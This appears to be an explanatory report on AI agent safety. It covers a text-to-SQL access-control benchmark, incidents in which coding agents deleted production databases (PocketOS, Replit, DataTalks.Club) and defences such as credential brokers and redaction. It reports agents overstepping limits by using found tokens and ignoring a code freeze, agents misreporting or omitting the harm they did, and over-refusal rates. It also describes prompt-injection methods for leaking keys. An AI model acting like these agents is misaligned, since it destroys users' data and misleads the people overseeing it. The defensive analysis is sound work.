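*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 21,502 question-role pairs across 53 databases and reports both kinds of mistake separately. The table gives results for five of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of all requests in which the model broke the rules, usually by answering when it should have refused. The second is the share in which it refused a permitted request.

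| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 2.0% | 10.5% / 0.7% | 17.8% / 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 3.0% | 7.7% / 1.8% | 13.3% / 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1% / 2.4% | 8.8% / 1.4% | 26.8% / 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% / 2.1% | 21.2% / 0.9% | 35.3% / 3.8% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% / 0.1% | 65.1% / 0.1% | 82.0% / 0.3% |

Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model trained specifically to write SQL, hardly ever refused. About 65% of the BIRD requests were forbidden, and the model's violation rate was almost exactly the same.

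The second figures look small partly because they are shares of all requests. Only 24% of the LiveSQLBench combinations were permitted, so GPT-5's 4.5% means it refused roughly a fifth of the requests it should have answered.

The first figures, however, overstate the number of leaks. In an average run on BIRD, the smaller GPT-5-mini broke the rules in 194 of 1,534 requests. In 126 of those, it used only columns that the role was allowed to see, typically to answer a different question from the one asked. The user got a misleading answer instead of the refusal they should have received, but no forbidden data. The model tried to read real, forbidden columns in about 69 cases, or 4.5% of requests.

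Fei and colleagues also tried hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the models. This reduced violations for four of the five models they tested, but GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. When it should have refused, GPT-5-mini guessed the names of hidden columns or answered from the columns it could see.

Training a model on examples of correct refusals reduced rule violations but increased wrongful refusals. After this training, Llama3-SQLCoder-8B broke the rules in 5.6% of Spider requests, down from 50.4%, and wrongly refused 20.4%, up from none.

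All the models in the two benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The tests were also easier than real use in one respect, because they gave the model the user's true role. The chatbot that Pedro and colleagues attacked revealed another user's data when the attacker merely claimed to be that user. Fei and colleagues recommend that the database enforce permissions whichever model an organisation chooses, so that a forbidden query fails even if the model wrongly allows it.

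## How agents destroy data without an attacker

Most reported cases of agents causing real harm involved no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of agent incidents and found 72 that had caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Only 10 of those involved an attacker. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases.

The best-documented losses include those at PocketOS, SaaStr and DataTalks.Club, because the people who lost the data published their own accounts.

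### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these events:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from real customers. It ran into a credential mismatch.
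2. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a storage disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent guessed that deleting the volume would affect only staging. This step comes from its own later explanation.
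5. It sent a single API request. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.
6. The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

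Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both give Friday 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, implies Saturday 25 April. Crane published his post that Saturday, which probably explains the difference.

### Crane's account and Railway's

Railway responded a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its employee Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the request that deleted the volume but differ on several other points.

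Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including some for a single project or environment, but that the token in this case covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Crane's complaint still seems partly right, because Abdelwahab does not say that the narrower tokens restrict operations within a project or environment. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

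Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane could not see or restore the off-site copies himself.

Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

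Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Both accounts can be true if Cooper counted from a later point than Crane did. Crane quotes an early reply from Cooper on X but later in the same post complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, so it is unclear when Cooper learned of the problem.

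### Where one change would have been enough

Each link in the chain offered a chance to prevent the loss.

| What happened | A single change that would have stopped the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion to fix a credential mismatch | The agent reports the mismatch and waits for an answer |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | PocketOS keeps the token where the agent cannot read it |
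| The token could delete volumes | Railway offers a token that can only manage domains |
| The agent guessed that the volume belonged to staging | The agent looks up what uses the volume before deleting it |
| One request deleted the volume immediately | Railway's API has the same 48-hour delay as its dashboard |
| The visible backups disappeared too | PocketOS keeps a recent copy outside Railway |

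Reporting the mismatch and looking up the volume both depend on the model's behaviour. The other changes would have worked whatever the model did, but if PocketOS had only had an outside copy, it would still have been offline while it restored the data.

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, with some justification, but his company had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. He said the company would never have stored it there if it had known what the token could do.

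### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts the applications its agent builds. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database containing 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent kept changing code despite repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the conversation.

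The agent could delete live data because Replit used one database for both development and production. Lemkin had assumed they were separate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development and production databases.

It is less clear what the agent misunderstood. SaaStr says the agent "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. According to Fortune's July 2025 report, this explanation came from the agent's own answers when questioned. The agent may have taken the empty results as a sign that the database was already broken, but no published log confirms this.

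The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback would also reverse database changes. Lemkin recovered the data. SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, so it may have been guessing.

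Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case to test whether the shared database was the cause. A user asks the agent to fix a search function during a code freeze, and the project's tests delete and recreate a table. Five current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database, but in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary one. Results varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6-luna did no damage in any of its 66 sessions, 60 of which were extra runs.

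This is good evidence that a shared database can lead to such a loss with current models, but weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin, because SaaStr describes destructive commands and does not mention a test run.

### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. He was using Claude Code and Terraform to set up another website. Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description, and records what it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in that file. Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him.

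The deletion took place on 26 February 2026, and Grigorev published his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in March. Grigorev (2026) writes that Claude advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and started to create it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

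While the agent worked, Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then reported that it could not finish the cleanup as planned and would run `terraform destroy`, which it called cleaner and simpler. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

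The old state file listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers. It also deleted the automated snapshots, which were Grigorev's backups.

Fortune (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. The missing state file explains the duplicates but does not fully explain the deletion. If the file had stayed on the old computer, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only the duplicates. Production was in danger once the agent started using the old file.

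Support staff at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, found a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and for not fully testing his backups.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce this deletion, but with less success. GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code caused no loss in three runs each. In a second version, set among cloud administration tools, none of the models they tried caused the loss. They suspect that public reports leave out too much of the conversation before the harmful command. The failed replications are therefore weak evidence against Grigorev's account.

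### The three cases compared

| | PocketOS | SaaStr and Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Do a routine task in staging | Change nothing during the freeze | Delete only the duplicate resources |
| Authority | A token for the whole Railway account | Direct access to a database that served both development and production | Access to the AWS account and permission to run Terraform |
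| Mistaken belief | Deleting the volume would affect only staging, according to the agent | Uncertain before the deletion; afterwards, that rollback was impossible | `terraform destroy` would remove only the duplicates |
| Outcome | Railway recovered the data after more than 30 hours | Lemkin recovered the data | AWS restored the data after 24 hours |

Each agent got its authority in a different way. The PocketOS agent found its credential, as in the searches described earlier. Replit's platform gave its agent access by default, and Grigorev let his agent run the commands while he watched.

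### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its actions. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane presented the reply as a written confession.

A log of the session would make some of these statements easy to check, because it would show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened the documentation. The agent also confessed to breaking a rule that, as quoted, did not cover what it had done. The rule prohibits destructive git commands, which act on code repositories, but the agent had sent a request to Railway, which is not a git command.

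The agent's reasons are much harder to verify. A model predicts the text of an explanation just as it predicts any other text. When Crane asked his question, the conversation probably already contained the rules, the request and its result, which is enough for the model to produce a convincing confession, whatever had led to the deletion. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations to confabulation, in which people sincerely give false reasons for their own behaviour. Both healthy people and patients with certain brain injuries do this. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people asked why they preferred one item to another often gave reasons that had not affected their choice.

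A leading question makes the answer even less informative. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked Replit's agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained most of what the agent then admitted.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared models' explanations with the quality of their judgments. Six models tried to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. In most sessions they then learned the correct ages and explained their choices. DeepSeek V4 referred to its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but when it saw the answers without any background, it had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%) and the highest average confidence (88%). The study used only three texts and no agents, so it applies to PocketOS only indirectly, but it shows that a model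 can criticise itself thoughtfully without having good judgment.

A better way to find the cause is to change one thing and see whether the model still makes the mistake. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions from their replications and returned each to the point just before the first harmful step. They then had the same model generate its next step five times under each change. At least one change cut the harm by half or more in 118 sessions. Removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, was enough in 63 sessions. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence was enough in 53, which suggests that the model had not identified the danger.

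Someone with the full PocketOS transcript could run the same kind of test, for example by adding a line saying that the volume held production data. If the agent then usually stopped, its claim that it had guessed wrong would be much more credible.

### What went wrong more than once

#### Production and staging confused

In all three cases, work that the user thought was separate from production could reach it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports the same problem in experiments with six small open-weight models and a fictional shop. On Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, 57 trials ended in permanent loss. In 23 of them, the agent ran a command meant to empty staging but emptied production instead. The researchers had put the production data in database 0, where every Valkey connection starts. An agent with a reasonable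 plan can therefore destroy the wrong data if production is the default target.

#### Instructions treated as permissions

Lemkin relied on a freeze and Crane on written safety rules. Both were instructions, which affect what a model is likely to do but not what a database or cloud service will accept. Permissions determine that, and Lemkin's database would have accepted the same commands with or without a freeze.

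Wang and colleagues tested the effect of restating a rule in the user's message, using the replications that each model most often got wrong. The models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions without the restatement and in 67% to 80% with it. This comparison is rough because only some of the replications had a rule to restate. Instructions can still affect what agents do. When Wang and colleagues ran the Replit case in Codex and Claude Code, both agents asked for permission because of the freeze.

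#### A destructive step chosen as a repair

The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both resorted to a broad deletion after something else failed. Developers often fix a test environment by deleting it and starting again, because its data is disposable. The same habit is dangerous when an agent is wrong about which environment it is in.

Agents may also treat backups as disposable. In 215 of the 392 trials in which Kaya and colleagues recorded a permanent loss, the agent deleted only a backup copy of the orders table. One task practically required this, because the agent had to remove everything not on a list that left out the backup. But agents also deleted the copy when the user asked them to free disk space. A backup stored beside the original data is at risk from the same agent.

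#### Misreporting afterwards

Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Lemkin also accused it of fabricating reports and user data, according to SFist (2025). When Grigorev asked Claude Code about his database, however, it told him plainly that the database was gone.

In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Kaya and colleagues found that at least 4% of the reports their agents wrote after causing damage missed or denied the change. In at least 20% of damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it ran out of turns. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, and Kaya and colleagues' figures are minimums because their scorer let some misleading reports pass.

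An agent that never notices the damage will leave it out of its report, so an omission is not necessarily an attempt to hide something. Wang and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions, and in none of them had the agent named the hazard before acting. Whether or not the omission is deliberate, the practical response for the user is to check the database directly.

### What publicised incidents cannot show

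These cases show that an agent can destroy production data during ordinary work, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without damage.

Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. The number without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used them more or become more likely to report their failures. The researchers expect their catalogue to over-represent the kinds of incident that people write about. Crane's post about the nine-second deletion and written confession had more than 6.8 million views within a week. A developer who loses a small database and restores it may never tell anyone outside the company.

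Near misses are even less visible. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents ran commands without approval, on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were temporary tables that the developers had meant to rebuild, so the organisation did not record a security incident. The same access could have led to a serious loss.

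Collections of complaints have a similar gap, because people post complaints when something goes wrong, so there is little about the sessions that went well. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) identified 547 safety failures in one such collection, problem reports that users had posted on GitHub, and concluded that the most consequential failures arose in ordinary tasks.

How important attackers seem depends on which incidents a list includes. Few of the cases of real harm that Wang and colleagues found involved an attacker, but 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers on commercial products did. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public records, labels real harm and demonstrations separately. It lists the Replit deletion as realised harm, and researchers' data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration.

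Catalogues also contain errors. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records they collected, and the original sources contradicted the reports in two more. One of those two reports blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* does not mention that Railway recovered the data.

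The cases also don't show which company's models are safest. Claude models were involved at both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, more than any other company's, and OpenAI's are second with 50. The researchers say these counts probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their deleted data only because their hosting companies had copies that the customers could not see, so these cases do not show that deleted data can usually be recovered. A better estimate of how often agents destroy data needs records of ordinary sessions as well as failures, such as the 20,574 coding sessions analysed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026).

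## Keeping secrets out of errors and the model's context

The agent at PocketOS could use the Railway token only because it could read the file containing the token. The strongest protection against both stray credentials and leaking error messages is to keep secrets out of the agent's reach. Developers can also write safer error messages, redact any secrets that still get through, and use tokens that expire quickly.

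### Taking the key out of the prompt

*Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a guide from Auth0, which sells login software, describes a mistake in a tool that sends push notifications. The notification service requires a key, so the developer makes `server_key` one of the tool's inputs. The developer then puts the key in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, so that the model can supply it. The key stays in the context window for the whole session, and anyone who persuades the model to repeat its instructions can obtain it.

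The fix is to remove the key from both places. The model supplies only the device and the message, and the tool's code reads the key from an environment variable just before it contacts the service.

Auth0 warns against two weaker measures. Telling the model never to reveal the key is unreliable because a prompt injection can get round the instruction. An ignore file such as `.cursorignore` lists files that a coding agent should not open, but it does not protect a secret that the developer's code has already put into the prompt.

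Auth0 also says that secrets can safely stay on the same machine as the agent, as long as they never enter the context window. This is reasonable for an agent whose tools are all fixed functions. But the shop's agent also has `run_command`, which can print the environment or open `.env`, so a single command could put those secrets into the context window.

### A broker that adds the key on the way out

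A credential broker is a separate program that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. Anthropic has built one into Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, and the keys stay in a vault outside it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains the procedure. If the shop's courier accepted its key in a header, a parcel lookup would work like this:

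1. The developer stores the key in the vault as `COURIER_KEY` and permits its use only in the headers of requests to `api.courier.example`.
2. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable `COURIER_KEY` contains a meaningless placeholder.
3. The agent runs a command that sends the lookup with the placeholder in a header.
4. As the request leaves the sandbox, Anthropic's software checks where it is going and where in the request the placeholder appears. If both match the settings, the software substitutes the real key and forwards the request.
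5. The courier's response returns to the sandbox.

If the lookup fails, the exception can include the whole request and every environment variable without exposing the key, because the program in the sandbox never had it. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the variable to an attacker's site, the attacker receives the placeholder.

Restricting substitution to headers matters because agents often build request bodies from material they are working on. If the broker also substituted keys in the body, an attacker could persuade the agent to post the placeholder as a comment on a permitted site, and the published comment would contain the real key. Developers have to set this restriction themselves because Anthropic's default allows substitution in both headers and bodies.

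Anthropic substitutes values only in outgoing requests. If a service responds with a new session token, it enters the sandbox unredacted, and so would a key that the service repeated in an error message. Some brokers also filter responses. Docker's open-source gateway for MCP servers, for example, has an option to scan traffic in both directions for anything resembling a secret.

Placeholders also fail when a program uses the key in a calculation instead of sending it. For example, some clients for Amazon's cloud sign each request with the key, and a signature made from the placeholder is invalid. PostgreSQL's standard password login has a similar problem, because the client proves it knows the password without sending it.

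For databases, the shop can use a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* also recommends this approach for other services. The application already runs `run_query` this way. The shop would need to move `run_command` into a container that holds a read-only copy of the returns policy and no `.env` file.

The guide's other approach is a proxy that decrypts the agent's web traffic, adds the key and encrypts the traffic again. This works with any web service, but the developer has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox, and some programs ignore proxy settings.

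### Why two companies removed the secrets

Anthropic originally ran Managed Agents with credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an attacker therefore only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain the tokens, and could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered limiting what each token could do, but decided that this relied on assumptions about what Claude could not do with a limited token, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox.

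GitHub took a similar approach with Agentic Workflows, which run agents on code repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent that runs in a container behind a firewall. A separate gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers, and a proxy holds the credential for the language model.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for hospitals that followed an audit, which had found credentials scattered across shell settings, `.env` files and configuration files that every account could read. Its broker runs beside each agent and also limits the frequency, size and destination of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker within those limits, but can't steal the credentials.

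### How well a broker works

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault from inside its sandbox. They sent an authenticated request to GitHub, which succeeded even though the program sending it had no key. They then looked for the key in environment variables, common credential files and the responses from three echo services, which return a copy of whatever they receive, and did not find it. All 16 checks had the expected result.

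The evidence is limited because the researchers work for the company that makes the vault and ran only a few checks. They did not test redirects, in which a permitted service forwards a request to another address, even though redirects are an obvious way for a key to leave an approved host.

One connection also failed. The vault put the key for an economic data service in a header, but the service needed it in the web address and rejected the request. The researchers scored such failures separately from the security checks, so the 16 results do not include it. The shop could have the same problem because its courier also needs the key in the address, and Anthropic's settings cover headers and bodies but not addresses.

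A broker also concentrates secrets in one place. In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta (2026) describes a gateway that stores each user's tokens for services such as GitHub and Slack, and acknowledges that this database is a high-value target. Attackers have already exploited such concentration. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, Hartman (2026) cites the March 2026 campaign that put credential-stealing code into packages of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many model providers. The campaign took an estimated 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials.

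Hartman proposes dividing the broker in two. One component decides whether to approve a request but never handles credentials, and the other delivers credentials but makes no decisions. The agent has to give a reason for each request, but the first component only stores the reason for later investigations. It does not use the reason to decide, because an agent under an attacker's influence could then argue its way to approval.

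### What the agent can still do without the key

A broker protects the credential but does not make every use of it safe. A broker that permits updates would still forward the shop's address correction, even though the statement has no WHERE clause.

In the GitLost attack of July 2026, researchers made an agent in GitHub's workflows leak private code by posting one public issue, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that the workflow was misconfigured. The researchers used the agent's access to the private code and did not need its credentials.

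Kenney and colleagues scored threats out of 25 before and after adding a vault. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, but only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the difference makes sense because a vault does not change what a key permits.

The broker can also check what each request does. In the shop, it could allow parcel lookups and refuse delivery bookings, even though the courier accepts the same key for both. But it could not check whether a lookup was for the right customer's parcel unless it also received the customer's identity. Similarly, Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's list, so the list should be short.

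### Errors that are safe for the model to read

Even with a broker, some of the application's own code must hold credentials, including the code behind `run_query`. If that code returns raw error text, the model may receive something like this:

```text
Query failed: could not connect to
postgresql://support_app:PASSWORD@db.shop.example:5432/shop
(connection refused)
```

To continue its work, the model needs to know what kind of failure occurred and whether to try again. Staff need more detail, but they can get it from the log. A safe error can therefore contain a code, a plain cause, advice on retrying and a reference number:

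```json
{
  "code": "DATABASE_UNAVAILABLE",
  "cause": "The orders database did not accept a connection.",
  "retry": "Once, after 30 seconds.",
  "reference": "E-7c41d9"
}
```

After 30 seconds, the agent retries the query. If the database is back, the customer gets an answer. If not, the agent can tell the customer that the shop can't look up orders at the moment and give them the reference number. Staff can search the log for `E-7c41d9` to find the time, host, exception type and query.

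A reference number also addresses travisbreaks's objection that developers could not match the TypeScript kit's proposed "Internal error" message to a log entry.

The safest way to produce these messages is to write them in advance. The code selects a message by the type of exception and never copies the exception's own text into it. For unexpected types, it returns a general message with a reference number. Removing secrets from the original text is less reliable, because the developer has to predict every form a secret might take.

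The advice on retrying should depend on the cause of the error. For the rejected login that led the shop's agent to look for another password, the error could have the code `DATABASE_LOGIN_REJECTED` and include an instruction not to retry, because staff must correct the settings. The agent could still ignore that instruction, so the shop should also remove the other password.

Some errors need more detail. If the model misspells a column name, the error can list the columns the model is allowed to use, since the application has probably already given it those names. The error should not list any other columns in the database.

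The log should not contain passwords either, and the agent should not be able to read it. Otherwise the agent could use `run_command` and the reference number to find everything the safe error left out.

### Redaction

Redaction is useful for text that a developer doesn't control, such as output from a shell command or an outside service. Filters commonly search for known prefixes, exact copies of stored secrets, or strings that look random.

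#### Known prefixes and exact matches

Prefix matching looks for the fixed openings that many providers give their keys. Chen and colleagues' search terms included `sk-` for OpenAI, `AKIA` for Amazon and `ghp_` for GitHub. Prefix matching can find keys that nobody has registered with the filter, but it misses ordinary passwords and keys from providers whose prefixes are not on its list. A general filter would probably miss the shop's courier key, `ck_7Qm2vT9xLw4`.

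Exact matching searches text for the secrets actually in use. Agentic Workflows does this before it uploads an agent's files, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. It collects the secrets that the workflow refers to, searches several types of text file for their values, and replaces each value with its first three characters followed by asterisks. This step runs even when the workflow has failed, which is when error messages are most likely to contain secrets. However, it runs after the agent has finished, so it protects the stored files but not the model's context window.

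A filter that searches for a password's exact text will miss partial or encoded copies. In the earlier example of the misread connection string, the password was `blue@fish` and the error exposed only `fish`, so the filter would have missed it. It would also miss `blue%40fish`, which is how the password appears when the developer encodes it correctly for a web address.

#### Measuring randomness

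Entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters. The formula is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the string made up of the character c, and the sum covers each different character once. The result is in bits per character. Random keys tend to score highly because they seldom repeat characters, while words and names repeat them more often.

Take the invented token `q7Rz2KmX9vTb4LwN`. It has 16 characters, all different, so each has a share of 1/16. Since log₂(1/16) is −4, each character contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25, and

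H = 16 × 0.25 = 4 bits per character.

The ordinary name `street_addresses` also has 16 characters. The letters *s* and *e* appear four times each, *t*, *r* and *d* appear twice each, and *a* and the underscore appear once each:

| Characters | Share of the string | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, e | 4/16 | 4/16 × 2 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| t, r, d | 2/16 | 2/16 × 3 = 0.375 | 1.125 |
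| a, underscore | 1/16 | 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Whole string | | | 2.625 |

A filter with a threshold between 2.625 and 4 would flag the token and ignore the name. Choosing a threshold is harder in practice because the highest possible score depends on the string's length. A string of *n* characters cannot score more than log₂ *n*, so the nine-character password `blue@fish` can't exceed 3.17. The harmless column name `delivery_notes` scores 3.47, so any threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag the column name.

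The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the first 16 letters of the alphabet, written in order, score 4, the same as the random token.

Hashes are a common cause of false positives. A hash is a fixed-length string, designed to look random, that a program calculates from a file or message, often to check whether the contents have changed. A 64-character hash written in the digits 0–9 and letters a–f usually scores about 3.8. The courier's key scores 3.81, so a filter can't distinguish them by entropy alone. If a filter removes hashes from a coding agent's tool results, the agent may lose the identifier it needs to find a particular version of the code.

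#### Encoding and splitting

Base64 is a standard way of writing data with letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns the courier's key into `Y2tfN1FtMnZUOXhMdzQ=`, which anyone can quickly decode but which contains neither the original value nor the prefix. The table is for a filter that holds the shop's secrets and has an entropy threshold of 3.7.

| Text in the tool result | Known prefix | Exact match | Entropy |
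|---|---|---|---|
| `ck_7Qm2vT9xLw4` (courier's key) | Missed, unless the shop adds `ck_` | Found | Found (3.81) |
| `blue@fish` (database password) | Missed | Found | Missed (3.17) |
| `blue%40fish` (the same password, encoded) | Missed | Missed | Missed (3.46) |
| `Y2tfN1FtMnZUOXhMdzQ=` (courier's key in Base64) | Missed | Missed | Found (4.12) |
| A typical 64-character hash | Ignored | Ignored | False alarm (about 3.8) |

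Splitting the key can defeat all three methods. If a planted instruction makes the agent write `ck_7Qm2` in one sentence and `vT9xLw4` in the next, neither half matches the stored value, and the entropy of a seven-character string can't exceed 2.81 bits per character. A filter that checks for the `ck_` prefix may also miss the first half if it requires a key of normal length.

A filter can check for encoded copies of each stored secret. Botsters says that its small project, *SEKS Broker*, removes credentials from responses in plain, Base64 and hexadecimal form. An attacker could get around this by asking for the key backwards or with a space between letters, so redaction is much better at preventing accidental leaks than at stopping attacks.

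#### Where to put the filter

To keep secrets out of the model's context, a filter must run before the application returns a tool result to the model. A second check on outgoing messages can catch secrets that the filter missed. For example, GitHub (2025) added a check to its MCP server that blocks a tool call to a public repository if it detects a secret in the call. By default, the user can override the block.

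Filters also need to cover every kind of error. API7's gateway scans tool results, but it lets a protocol error through if there is no result to scan. The mcp-searxng fault returned a user name and password in a protocol error, so a filter with this gap could have missed them.

GitHub publishes no detection rate for its redaction step. The shop can test its own filter by planting fake secrets in tool output, including encoded and split ones, and counting how many reach the model. It should also count how many harmless results the filter damages, because staff may switch off a filter that often interrupts their work.

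GitHub's documentation includes an example of an optional extra check with TruffleHog, an open-source secret scanner. The check reports only secrets that TruffleHog has verified, which should reduce false alarms but leaves out working secrets that TruffleHog cannot test.

### Tokens that expire quickly

A leaked credential does less harm if it soon stops working and permits little. Hartman's proposal, an individual draft that expired in September 2026 without becoming a standard, compares three ways for a broker to provide access:

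- The broker acts as a proxy, and the agent never receives a credential.
- The broker uses its long-lived credential to obtain a temporary, narrow token and gives that to the agent.
- The broker gives the agent the long-lived credential and schedules its cancellation.

Hartman recommends temporary tokens wherever a service supports them, because a proxy slows each request and can stop every agent if it fails. Major cloud providers already issue such tokens, and GitHub can issue ones that cover only selected repositories. The third method is for old services that offer no alternative. If the cancellation fails, the agent's copy of the credential keeps working.

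Posta prefers the proxy for most large organisations. He argues mainly that a temporary token is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory. Hartman would bind each token to a private key held by the agent, so that a thief with only the token could not use it. But the service has to check for that key with every request, and Posta points out that GitHub's personal tokens and most business software do not support this. Binding also fails against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent has the private key.

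A token that lasted ten minutes would have made the shop's courier leak much less serious. The customer received the link while the courier's service was down, so the token would probably have expired before the link worked. An automated attacker can act much faster. Hartman's sample request is for a 60-second token, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so expiry alone would not have saved the data, though limiting the token to web domains would have.

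### Responding to a leak

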